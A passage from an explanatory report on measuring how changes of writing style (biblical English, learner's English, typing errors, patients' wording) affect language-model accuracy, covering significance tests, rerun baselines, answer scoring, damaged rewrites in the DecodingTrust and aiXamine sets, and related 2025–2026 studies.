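The same drop of 1.72 points could be strong or weak evidence, and the published table doesn't show which. This missing information hardly matters for the Bible set at p = 0.6, where $z$ lies between 7.0 and 9.9. But a tester who wrongly treated the two Shake-W accuracies as independent would get a $z$ of 1.46 and would probably dismiss a drop that might be real. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that this mistake typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when comparing a language model with a compressed copy of itself.

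They recommend an exact version of the test, which treats the flips like coin tosses and calculates the probability directly. This matters when there are few flips. On Augment, GPT-4's net loss was 5. If exactly five sentences flipped, all from right to wrong, $z$ would be 2.24, which appears significant. But the probability that five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold.

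Kübler and colleagues test only for losses because they want to know whether compression has damaged a model. A style test should normally look for gains too, since a rewrite can make a text easier. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether rewording a question or shuffling the answer options affected models that read mammograms. One Qwen model had a significant change, and its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

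Testing ten styles also gives ten chances of a false alarm. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the threshold for $z$ to about 2.81. To calculate a margin of error for an average across styles, the tester should draw random samples of whole texts, each with all its versions, because the eleven versions of one review are not independent.

McNemar's test detects a change in accuracy but not inconsistency. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) compared a model with a copy that stored some of its intermediate results less precisely. The copy correctly answered 63 questions that the original got wrong, and got 61 wrong that the original had answered correctly. The test showed no sign of a change in accuracy (p = 0.93).

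### How often a model disagrees with itself

A model can give different answers to the same input. One cause is deliberate randomness in choosing words, which testers can usually switch off. Another is rounding. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the time. If two words are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks.

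Rane measured this by running Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with randomness switched off. Restarting the model changed 24.56% of its texts, but only 1.38% of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. Sending the same questions in a different order raised the share of answers that switched to 1.72%. Kübler and colleagues found similar results for Llama 3.1 8B, with 1.31% of scores changing on a plain rerun and 2.4% to 2.8% changing with different hardware or software.

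A flip rate of 2% on restyled reviews could therefore mean almost nothing. The tester should run the original texts several times, calculate the flip rate between those runs, and subtract it:

$$F_{\text{excess}} = F_{\text{style}} - F_{\text{self}}$$

Two runs are not enough to estimate $F_{\text{self}}$. Among Rane's three restarts, one pair differed on 25 questions and another on 62. Using the pair with 25 differences as the baseline made an unchanged model fail a test for changes, so Rane recommends at least three runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) also warns about estimates from two runs. It reports totals from 0 flips for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so one model's baseline can't be used for another model.

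The baseline also depends on the task. In Rane's tests of harmless changes to how the model ran, at most 0.41% of answers to general-knowledge questions flipped, but the rate was 4.5% to 6.5% on long mathematics problems, because a long chain of reasoning gives one changed word more chances to alter the result. A model that only has to write "positive" or "negative" should have a low baseline, but the baseline may be higher if the model reasons at length first. Testers who run an open model themselves can remove this variation with software that always does the sums in the same order. With that software, Rane's outputs matched word for word across restarts, but the model ran about 4% slower.

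The plain paraphrases from the control set provide a second baseline. If 1% of answers flip on a rerun, 5% on a plain paraphrase and 12% in biblical English, rewording accounts for about four points and the biblical style for another seven.

### Being right every time

The fair baseline for all-styles accuracy is the share of reviews the model gets right every time when the tester runs the original eleven times. Those runs give the model as many chances to make a mistake as one run on each of the eleven versions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether a system gets the same result, success or failure, on repeated attempts at one task.

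*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured errors across variants of a question and across repeated attempts together. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the picture layout. Each model answered each question six times.

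Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right, four times each. If a model answered question $j$ correctly in $c_j$ of its six tries, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A question with six right answers contributes 1, and one with five contributes 5/15, or one third. One mistake in a family's 24 tries therefore cuts its score from 1 to one third. The table shows the five best models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5.

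| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right every time, whole family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Much of that increase is arithmetic. A model that was right 97.8% of the time and made mistakes at random would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

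Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. In a style test, if a model misreads a biblical-style review on every run, the style or the rewrite is a likely cause. If it misreads the review on one run in six, it may misread the original just as often.

The strict score also works where a flip rate would not, because some variants have a different correct answer from the original and a model should change its answer. But the variants are small edits, not changes of style. Questions with images made up 58% of the test and accounted for most of the errors. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were building the test, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on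 everyday questions.

### Scoring free-text answers

Correct answers are easy to count only if the model replies in the requested format. DecodingTrust's prompt asked for exactly "positive" or "negative". A model might instead reply "The reviewer enjoyed it", "Mixed, but mostly favourable" or, after a review written in a biblical style, "Verily, it is good". A program that searches for the two labels would reject all three replies, so the unfamiliar style would appear to lower the model's accuracy even if it had changed only the wording of the reply.

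The tester should write the scoring rules before running the test and apply the same ones to every style. Sensible rules accept any reply that clearly means one of the labels and put the rest, including refusals and empty replies, in a third category, "no valid answer". For film reviews, replies in that category count as wrong, since leaving them out can inflate a model's accuracy. A model that gets 700 of 872 reviews right, gets 72 wrong and refuses 100 has an accuracy of 80.3%, but leaving out the refusals would raise it to 90.7%.

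Reporting refusals separately for each style shows how much they contribute to a drop in score. Kelly and colleagues did this and found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries. Counting those refusals as correct would have raised its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

For longer answers, testers often use a second language model as a judge. Kelly and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the question, the model's reply and a reference answer, and asked for a yes-or-no grade. They then had Claude Fable 5.2 check the replies marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right. This check could not find wrong replies that Gemini had accepted. Faghih and colleagues used four judges and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including both GPT models.

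A judge can also be sensitive to style. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that models judging whether a passage was biased could change their verdict when the text became noisy, even though its meaning had not changed. In a style test, this kind of judging error would look like a weakness of the model under test. One precaution is to show the judge the original question and the reference answer, never the restyled question. The reply may still imitate the style, so people should grade a sample of replies from every style and compare their grades with the judge's.

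Some tasks, such as summaries, need a grade on a scale rather than a yes or no. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such grades and advise against converting them to "pass" and "fail", which throws away information. For a style test, a program would randomly swap the grades for the original and restyled versions within each pair, thousands of times, and count how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

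### Setting a passing level

No accuracy is good enough for every purpose, so the passing level should depend on what errors cost. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages, and the alternative is to have a person read them. A wrong answer costs $C_e$. A person costs $C_h$ per message and makes mistakes at a rate of $h$. If the model's running cost is negligible, the model is the cheaper choice for style $s$ when

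$$A_s > 1 - h - \frac{C_h}{C_e}$$

If an error costs £5, a person costs 35p per message and people misread 3% of messages, the model must be right at least 90% of the time to cost no more than a person. GPT-4 would miss that threshold on the Bible set, where it scored 83.14%. It scored 90.60% on tweets at p = 0.6, but with 872 sentences the margin of error is about 1.9 points either way, so the true figure could easily be below 90%.

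Some errors may cost more than others. If missing a complaint costs £20 and wrongly flagging a happy customer costs £1, a hundred errors could cost anything from £100 to £2,000. The tester should report the two error rates separately for each style, because a new style may push the model towards one answer without changing its accuracy much. This matters even more for an emergency desk, where treating an ongoing attack as over is far worse than treating a finished one as ongoing.

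How the model will be used also determines which measure should have a passing level. If each message arrives once, the overall error rate depends on the accuracy in each style and how common that style is, so biblical English could be almost ignored. Second-language English should still count even where it is rare, because the same people would face the errors every time they wrote. A minimum accuracy for the worst style protects them better than an average does. A limit on the flip rate makes most sense where the same information arrives in several forms, as when an emergency desk receives a tweet and a news report about the same attack.

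A passing level also needs a rule for unclear results, because a drop that is not statistically significant may still be too large, particularly if the test set is small. Rane's procedure for software changes, which adapts easily to style, allows three verdicts. The tester first states the largest acceptable drop, then calculates a range of plausible values for the true drop. The model passes if the whole range is below the limit and fails if the whole range is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

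Suppose the limit is a drop of three points, and GPT-4 drops 1.72 points on Shake-W. If only 15 sentences flipped, the 90% range runs from 1.0 to 2.4 points, and the model passes. If 113 flipped, the range runs from −0.3 to 3.7 points, and the tester needs more sentences to decide.

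## Telling a weak model from a damaged test

A model may score badly on rewritten film reviews because of a flaw in the test. The rewriter may have dropped the reviewer's opinion, or the scoring program may have misread the model's reply. The new texts may also be harder for any reader to understand, for reasons unrelated to style.

### Rewrites that lost their verdict

One review in the DecodingTrust set calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", which is praise. *aiXamine* prints all ten rewrites of it. Most keep the praise, but some do not:

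| Version | What became of the praise | Is "positive" still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | "a most refreshingly serious look at young women" | Yes |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | "a soberly sad look on young women" | Doubtful; it could be a complaint |
| Bible, p = 0 | "a refreshingly serious look at young women", plus "the lace of the skirt" | Yes, despite the skirt |
| Poetry, p = 0 | "Though laced with humour and fanciful touches, the film's young ladies' view" | Nobody can tell; the sentence stops before its verdict |
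| Poetry, p = 0.6 | "the film's cheeky view of female life" | Doubtful |
| Tweet, p = 0.6 | "a refreshing look at teenage girls" | Yes |

A model that reads "soberly sad" as criticism gets no credit, although many people would read it the same way. The poetry version is unfinished, so the model has to guess. Its opening "Though" even suggests that something less pleasant than humour will follow, so a careful reader might well choose "negative".

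A reversed verdict would be worse than a missing one. The online documentation of aiXamine probably lists the wrong original for one review, which makes the rewrite appear to reverse the verdict. It pairs the original "You wo n't not like roger" with a romantic-poetry version that begins "Ye won't like roger". Another supposed original in the same table contains "oddly liketh", which a modern reviewer is unlikely to have written. The misspelled version of that sentence has "oddly likable", and a program that only adds misspellings and spaces could not have turned "liketh" into "likable". The real review of Roger may therefore have said "won't like". A tester who finds a reversed verdict should look up the sentence in SST-2 before blaming the rewriter.

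A few examples can't show how common the damage is. The human ratings of paraphrase quality mentioned earlier are only a rough guide, because the label can still be correct for a bad paraphrase. For example, the biblical version with the skirt loses the film's humour but still conveys the reviewer's approval. The share of wrong labels should therefore be lower than the share of bad paraphrases.

### A possible ceiling

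If many labels are wrong, even a perfect reader will get a mediocre score, and the scores of better models will level off at about the same point. The results in *aiXamine*, published in April 2025, fit this pattern. The table compares some of them with the 2023 scores from DecodingTrust. All figures are accuracy in percent, and the four styles are at p = 0.6.

| Model | Misspellings | Tweet | Shakespeare | Bible | Poetry |
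|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 87.39 | 80.96 | 64.56 | 63.07 | 69.27 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 93.81 | 90.60 | 83.14 | 83.14 | 85.78 |
| GPT-4o | 92.89 | 89.56 | 82.34 | 81.31 | 85.78 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 91.97 | 88.65 | 82.00 | 80.05 | 83.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.58 | 90.83 | 84.52 | 83.60 | 87.39 |
| Grok 3 | 94.50 | 90.83 | 85.21 | 83.49 | 86.93 |
| ALLaM-7B | 93.69 | 89.79 | 83.37 | 80.28 | 84.86 |
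| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.34 | 89.66 | 82.30 | 79.46 | 84.37 |

On the Bible set, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 20 points. Two years later, the best newer model beat GPT-4 by less than half a point, or four sentences out of 872. The models scored much higher on the misspelled reviews, so the underlying film reviews are not what makes the Bible set hard.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, has the most striking score, but it isn't comparable with the others. Every other score in the table corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 872, but Llama's ten scores fit a total of 774. The documentation suggests this is because the program first tests a model on the original reviews, then tests it in the ten styles only on those it got right. If so, Llama misjudged 98 originals and wasn't tested on their biblical versions. Its accuracy on the whole Bible set could be anywhere from 70.5%,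 if it had got all 98 wrong, to 81.8%, if it had got them all right.

The program evidently did not apply this rule to the other models, since none of them would get all 872 originals right. ALLaM-7B, an open model for Arabic and English with 7 billion parameters, is therefore a better example of a small model. It scored 80.28% on the Bible set, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek Chat.

Damaged labels would explain this clustering, but so would a shared weakness. Developers train their models on many of the same web pages, so the models may all misread the same biblical phrases. GPT-4 got 147 of the biblical reviews wrong and Grok 3 got 144 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 24. A much larger overlap would be consistent with either damaged reviews or a shared weakness, so comparing the models' mistakes would not show which is the cause.

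The direct test is to have people label the rewrites without seeing the originals. Suppose they find that a share $r$ of the rewrites now expresses the opposite opinion and a share $u$ has no clear verdict. A model that reads perfectly, and guesses when there is no verdict, would score about

$$1 - r - \frac{u}{2}$$

If 8% of the biblical reviews had their verdicts reversed and 16% had no verdict, a reader who judged the rest correctly and guessed on those without a verdict would score about 84%, roughly where the models' scores stopped. A model could still score higher if it recognised the original review behind the rewrite and remembered its label.

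If people agreed with the SST-2 labels on about 84% of the biblical versions and 95% of the originals, the models would already be close to the highest score the test allows. If people agreed on 94% of the biblical versions, the models would have a real weakness of about ten points. Running the strongest models of 2026 on the same reviews would be a cheaper test. A score of 92% would rule out a ceiling near 84%, but another score of 84% could mean either that the test is damaged or that the newer models share the weakness.

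Some of the earlier findings hold whether or not the labels are damaged. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on the same biblical reviews, so damaged labels cannot explain why GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower. But they could explain much of GPT-4's 11-point drop from the original reviews and the apparent difference in difficulty between tweets and the Bible.

### Scores below chance

*aiXamine* also reports on two models that seem to have collapsed. Both are versions of Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that their developers trained them further on reasoning written by that larger model. Over the ten rewritten versions, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 30.51% and the 7-billion-parameter model 14.07%, while random guessing would score 50%.

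*aiXamine* concludes that robustness to unfamiliar text depends on how a model is distilled, but a more likely explanation for the low scores is that the scoring program failed to read the models' answers. A model that really chose the wrong answer to a two-way question 86% of the time would have to be good at telling the answers apart, because swapping its "positive" and "negative" labels would make it 86% accurate. However, even a competent model can score close to zero if the program finds no valid answer in most of its replies and counts those as wrong. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output usually reason at length before they answer, and a program that expects a single word could easily miss the label at the end.

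The same two models also failed on other tasks with short answers. On SST-2 sentences that attack programs had altered, the larger one scored 0.00% and the smaller one 2.70%. Both scored 0.00% on a task where they had to say whether one sentence follows from another.

All ten of the larger model's scores are multiples of 1/197, and all ten of the smaller model's are multiples of 1/91. For example, 53 out of 197 is 26.90%, and 7 out of 91 is 7.69%. This suggests that the program counted only 197 reviews for the larger model and 91 for the smaller. If it followed the rule in the documentation, these are the original reviews that each model got right, which would be 22.6% and 10.4% of the 872. Always answering "positive" would get about half of the 872 right. The models would therefore have been failing on ordinary film reviews, before any change of style. This is an inference from rounded percentages,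 and confirming it would require the models' actual replies.

Less extreme scores may have the same cause. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models averaged 62.70% (14 billion parameters) and 66.36% (7 billion), which the researchers take as evidence that a larger model is not always more robust. But the individual scores fit totals of 555 and 546 reviews, so each model would have got less than two thirds of the originals right. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B would have got 89% right. It seems more likely that Qwen2.5 14B often replied in the wrong format than that it is so much worse at recognising praise in plain English.

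Testers can catch this fault early by scoring the original reviews first and reading a sample of the replies, especially those the program marked as wrong. They should also leave room for long reasoning and ask for the final label in a fixed form. *aiXamine* uses a fixed form elsewhere, when a language model judges whether another model has refused a request. The judge must explain its choice briefly and then put the verdict in double square brackets so that a program can find it.

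### When the new texts are simply harder

Even when the labels are correct and the answers are read correctly, a lower score doesn't prove that a model copes badly with change. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) studied shifts between domains (kinds of text, such as book reviews and airline reviews). They argue that testers should compare a model's score with two baselines.

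Suppose a model learns from a source domain and is then tested on a target domain. Call its score $ST$. Let $SS$ be its score when both the training and the test come from the source, and $TT$ its score when both come from the target. Then

$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

Most researchers report the source drop. The target drop is the loss compared with a model trained on the target domain. The source drop minus the target drop is $SS - TT$, which measures how much harder the target domain is than the source domain.

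Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three domains. A model trained and tested on the same domain scores 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C. The table shows four possible moves between domains.

| Move | Score after the move | Source drop | Target drop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 75 | 15 | 5 | B is harder, and the model also transfers imperfectly |
| A to C | 75 | 15 | −5 | C is harder, which explains the whole drop |
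| C to A | 85 | −15 | 5 | A is easier, which hides a real loss |
| C to B | 85 | −15 | −5 | The model transfers well |

The model loses 15 points in each of the first two rows. But it does better on C than a model trained on C, so calling it fragile would be a mistake.

The researchers measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts, covering 21 models and seven tasks. For the large language models, "learning from" a domain meant seeing four solved examples from it in the prompt, without retraining. For GPT-4 on sentiment, the worst source drop was 11.0 points and the worst target drop was 2.0. Among the models given examples in the prompt, differences in difficulty accounted for 94% of the variation in the source drop on sentiment. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often comes from moving to a harder domain, and that tests built to be difficult make models look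 less robust than they are.

The same calculation is possible for style, because Wang and colleagues also tested both GPT models with eight solved examples in the prompt. The examples were either ordinary film reviews or written in the same style as the test. The table gives the drops in percentage points, with all rewrites at p = 0.6.

| Style | GPT-3.5 source drop | GPT-3.5 target drop | GPT-4 source drop | GPT-4 target drop |
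|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 7.22 | 0.00 | 2.87 | 0.16 |
| Shakespeare | 22.97 | 6.50 | 9.10 | 0.96 |
| Bible | 25.72 | 6.34 | 12.65 | 1.41 |
| Poetry | 18.39 | 6.66 | 7.91 | 1.22 |

With ordinary examples, GPT-4 scored 12.65 points lower on biblical reviews than on the originals. Switching to biblical examples recovered only 1.41 of those points, barely more than the variation between repeated trials. Most of the loss therefore did not come from a mismatch between the examples and the test. In the three older styles, GPT-3.5 gained considerably more from matching examples.

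This result fits the idea of a ceiling, but the target drop can't distinguish hard texts from damaged ones, because difficult language and wrong labels both lower $TT$. A model also learns far less from eight examples than from full training. If it doesn't know an old word of praise, it probably won't learn it from eight short reviews unless one of them uses it. GPT-4 could therefore be somewhat unfamiliar with biblical English despite its small target drop.

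### Relabelling by people

Because many faults look alike in the final score, testers should check the rewrites before they run any models. The most important check is to have people label the rewrites again. Three people per review is reasonable, since a majority can settle most disagreements. They should choose between "positive", "negative" and "cannot tell" without seeing the original review, because someone who has just read "refreshingly serious" in the original is likely to interpret "soberly sad" in the rewrite more kindly.

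The people checking the reviews also need to understand the style or be allowed to look up words. Otherwise they will mark difficult reviews as damaged, and the test will lose its most useful items. Their set should include some original reviews, mixed in as a baseline, because people sometimes disagree with the SST-2 labels even in plain English. If they disagree with 5% of the original labels and 15% of the biblical ones, the rewriting probably damaged about 10% of the reviews.

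If the budget is too small to relabel every review, a random sample is better than only the reviews that a model got wrong. Relabelling only the errors would be misleading because it would miss cases where the model got credit for matching a damaged label. With a sample of 200 reviews per style and damage in 10% of them, the estimated damage rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

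Some tasks have no label to check. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether chatbots respond differently to wording that earlier research associates with women or with men. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. The women-associated version added hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words such as "we", while the men-associated version was more direct. Across four models, the women-associated wording generally led to plainer and less formal documents, though the effect was weak for resignation letters. Signing off with a woman's or man's name made virtually no difference.

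To check the meaning, the researchers showed four raters 60 rewritten requests next to the originals and asked how similar the tasks were, without revealing the type of rewrite. They excluded one rater who had misunderstood the instructions. By majority vote of the other three, 57 of the 60 rewrites (95%) kept the task, though with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. The researchers had removed rewrites that looked like answers to the request before drawing the sample, so the check does not show how often GPT-4 answered a request instead of rewriting it.

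They also report how far the raters agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.45, which is low, partly because more than half of the ratings were "identical". When most ratings are the same, chance produces a lot of agreement, and a few disputes lower alpha sharply.

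Raters who vote on whether two requests are broadly similar can also miss small changes that matter. In one published example, a student asked for help writing an email to a professor. The women-associated version asked the model to "guide me on how to write" it. A model could reasonably respond with advice instead of a finished email, and advice is likely to be less formal. Testers should therefore ask raters about the difference in meaning that determines the result, which here is whether the user wants advice or a finished email.

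### A language model as a second checker

People can't read every rewrite in a large test set, so testers often use an automatic measure of similarity. Krishna and colleagues reviewed how 23 earlier papers evaluated style transfer and found that some, including two from 2017, did not score meaning separately. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) compared more than a dozen automatic measures with human judgements of 14,000 sentence pairs. None came close to matching those judgements, and some were unsuitable for style transfer.

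Today a language model can read both texts and answer specific questions about them. For film reviews, a suitable list would be:

1. Does the rewrite express an opinion of the film?
2. Is that opinion on the same side as in the original?
3. Is it about as strong?
4. Is the rewrite free of new reasons for liking or disliking the film?

Answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to check than a similarity score out of 100, because a "no" shows what is wrong. The unfinished poetry version fails the first question. The biblical version with the skirt passes all four, although it would probably lose points for overall similarity.

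The judge needs testing against the reviews that people have relabelled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites are damaged, and the judge finds 90 of them but also rejects 45 good ones. Removing everything it rejects leaves 865 rewrites, of which only 10 are damaged. But if the judge rejected the 45 good ones because it couldn't understand the old words, removing them also makes the test easier, particularly for models similar to the judge. It is therefore better to have people check the rejected rewrites before discarding them, and to report scores on both the full and the filtered set.

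### Realism

A rewrite can keep its label and still be something nobody would write. Van Koevering and Field also tested for this by having three people rate requests from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (seems like a real prompt), without telling them which were rewrites. Real requests averaged 4.37 and rewritten ones 3.84.

The women-associated rewrites account for almost all of the difference. They averaged only 3.35, while the men-associated ones averaged 4.33, practically the same as real requests. One women-associated request for help with a cover letter includes both "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" within a few sentences. Some of the effect on the chatbots' replies may therefore come from unnatural prompts rather than from the features that women use more often. The researchers acknowledge that their checks do not rule out such side effects. Using only one or two of these features in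 each rewrite would make the comparison fairer.

A test report should therefore give the realism rating for each style separately. For tweets or second-language English, raters should compare the machine's versions with real examples. Film reviews in biblical style hardly exist, so testers could ask a few people to write some and mix these with the machine's versions. If raters find the human versions much more natural, the test partly measures how models cope with bad imitations.

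### Using the paraphrase control

As a last check, people should also relabel a sample of the plain paraphrases described earlier, because paraphrasing can make a label wrong even when the style doesn't change. If the original label no longer fits 3% of the paraphrases and 12% of the biblical versions, most of the wrong labels in the biblical versions come from adding the biblical style.

With labels for all three versions, testers can also calculate accuracy on only the reviews that kept the same verdict in all three. Suppose a model scores 94% on the originals, 91% on the paraphrases and 83% on the biblical versions, but 95%, 94% and 91% on the reviews that kept their verdict. The gap between paraphrase and biblical style shrinks from eight points to three. The smaller gap is a better estimate of the effect of style, but it may be too low, because reviews with blunt opinions are the most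 likely to keep their verdict when rewritten and are also the easiest to classify.

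## What changes of style do in tasks closer to real use

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same kind of rewriting to school maths problems, patients' messages, research papers and scientific claims, which people are more likely to give a model than film reviews in biblical English. Some changes of style made no measurable difference, while others reduced even a strong model's accuracy by about a fifth.

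### Learner's English and typing errors

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six benchmarks in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. A rule-based program rewrote each question as a beginner in English as a second language (ESL) might write it, with missing articles, unusual word order and simpler vocabulary. The program had eight settings, each modelled on the influence of one first language, such as Arabic or French. A second program then added typing errors to either the original question or the ESL version, so each question existed in four forms.

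The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The drops are in percentage points, averaged over the eight language settings, with typing errors at the heaviest of three levels.

| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Drop: learner's English | Drop: typing errors | Sum of the two | Drop: both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 28.2 |
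| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 21.5 | 19.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 |

On these problems, the sum of the separate drops is within about four points of the combined drop for every pairing of model and language setting at this level of typing errors.

The sum is less reliable on other benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was within about a point of the combined drop for three models but overestimated Llama 3 8B's by 11 points, possibly because a model that is already doing badly has less accuracy left to lose. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares each reply with a reference reply, the combined drop was one to three points larger than the sum. That difference is hard to trust because the judge agreed with people on only 72% of 96 comparisons. A tester can use the sum as a rough forecast but should still run the combined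 test.

In the two middle columns of the table, typing errors lowered the two strong models' scores by about a third as much as the small models' scores, as one would expect if strong models are better at guessing the intended word. Learner's English lowered all four models' scores by about 20 points, though it would be strange for GPT-5.2 and Llama 3 8B to be equally bad at reading it.

Damaged questions would explain this. If the program removed a fact needed to solve the problem, no model could recover it. Liu and colleagues compared 360 of the learner's versions with the originals and judged that only 60% to 73% of them, depending on the language setting, kept both the meaning and the key information.

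A question can evidently fail this check and still be answerable. Only 63% of questions passed it with the heaviest typing errors, yet GPT-5.2 lost less than six points on the maths problems, perhaps because a reader can often work out a misspelt word from its letters and context. The 20-point drop is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the effect of this kind of English. The drop also varied a lot between settings. GPT-5.2 lost 9 points with the French setting and 25 with the Arabic one, though these settings are sets of rules in a program and may not match how French or Arabic speakers write English.

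Stronger models did not always handle typing errors better. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model's replies follow explicit instructions, heavy typing errors lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.5 points and Llama 3 8B's by 18.3. Typing errors can alter a keyword that the program later looks for, and a model that copies the misspelt keyword will fail the check however capable it is.

### Treatment advice

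The researcher Abinitha Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test medical models on exam questions. But people then use the models for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model on patients' messages, using 61 invented cancer cases and 147 real posts from a Reddit forum. A language model made the messages sound more uncertain ("maybe", "I think") or more colourful ("wow", "really"), and a simple program changed the spelling, spacing or capitals. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test. They also ran the original messages more than once and subtracted the changes in advice that occurred without any edits.

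The table shows the effect on advice to manage at home. The second column is the extra share of answers that changed in either direction. The third is the extra share that changed to home care when clinicians had said the patient needed more care than that. Both are in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
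| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Colourful wording had the largest effect. It can also change the content, since "a really bad headache" is worse than "a bad headache". But a more severe symptom should lead to more care, so this would not explain why models wrongly sent more patients home. An exclamation such as "wow" may have made some messages sound less serious.

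Gourabathina and colleagues reported that overall accuracy did not change, so fewer mistakes of other kinds must have offset the extra cases of too little care. A single accuracy figure would not show this shift towards what may be the more harmful kind of error.

The same researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, and accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with every change they tried. The drops were similar for typing errors, capitals and swapping the patient's gender. Because such different changes had almost the same effect, the cause is probably something all the altered versions share, but the results don't show what it is.

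Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave similar messages to 36 medical students and four models, and concluded that changes of style and gender affect the models more than the students. The evidence for this is weak because they measured it with mutual information, which is how much the answers to the original messages reveal about the answers to the altered ones. Mutual information is low whenever nearly all the messages get the same answer, even if altering the messages changes none of the answers.

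If a model recommended home care in 2% of cases and students did so in 40%, and neither ever changed an answer, the model's mutual information would be 0.10 and the students' 0.67, so the model would look much less stable. The models almost never recommended home care, so a flip rate, the share of answers that change, would have been a fairer measure. The researchers did use a flip rate when they turned written cases into conversations or summaries, and the students' answers changed about 20 percentage points more often than the models' did.

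### Medical questions in four registers

A model's internal activity can also be sensitive to style. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from this activity whether an answer is correct, so it could flag a wrong answer before it reaches a patient. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on textbook-style questions and tested them on questions in other registers.

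The experiment used 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of clinical notes and casual internet English. The probes were trained on 400 questions and tested on the other 100, as well as on 84 unedited questions that members of the public had posted online. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

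| Model | Textbook | Average drop in the other three registers | Real patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.542 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.768 | 0.085 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.795 | 0.126 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.802 | 0.104 | 0.680 |

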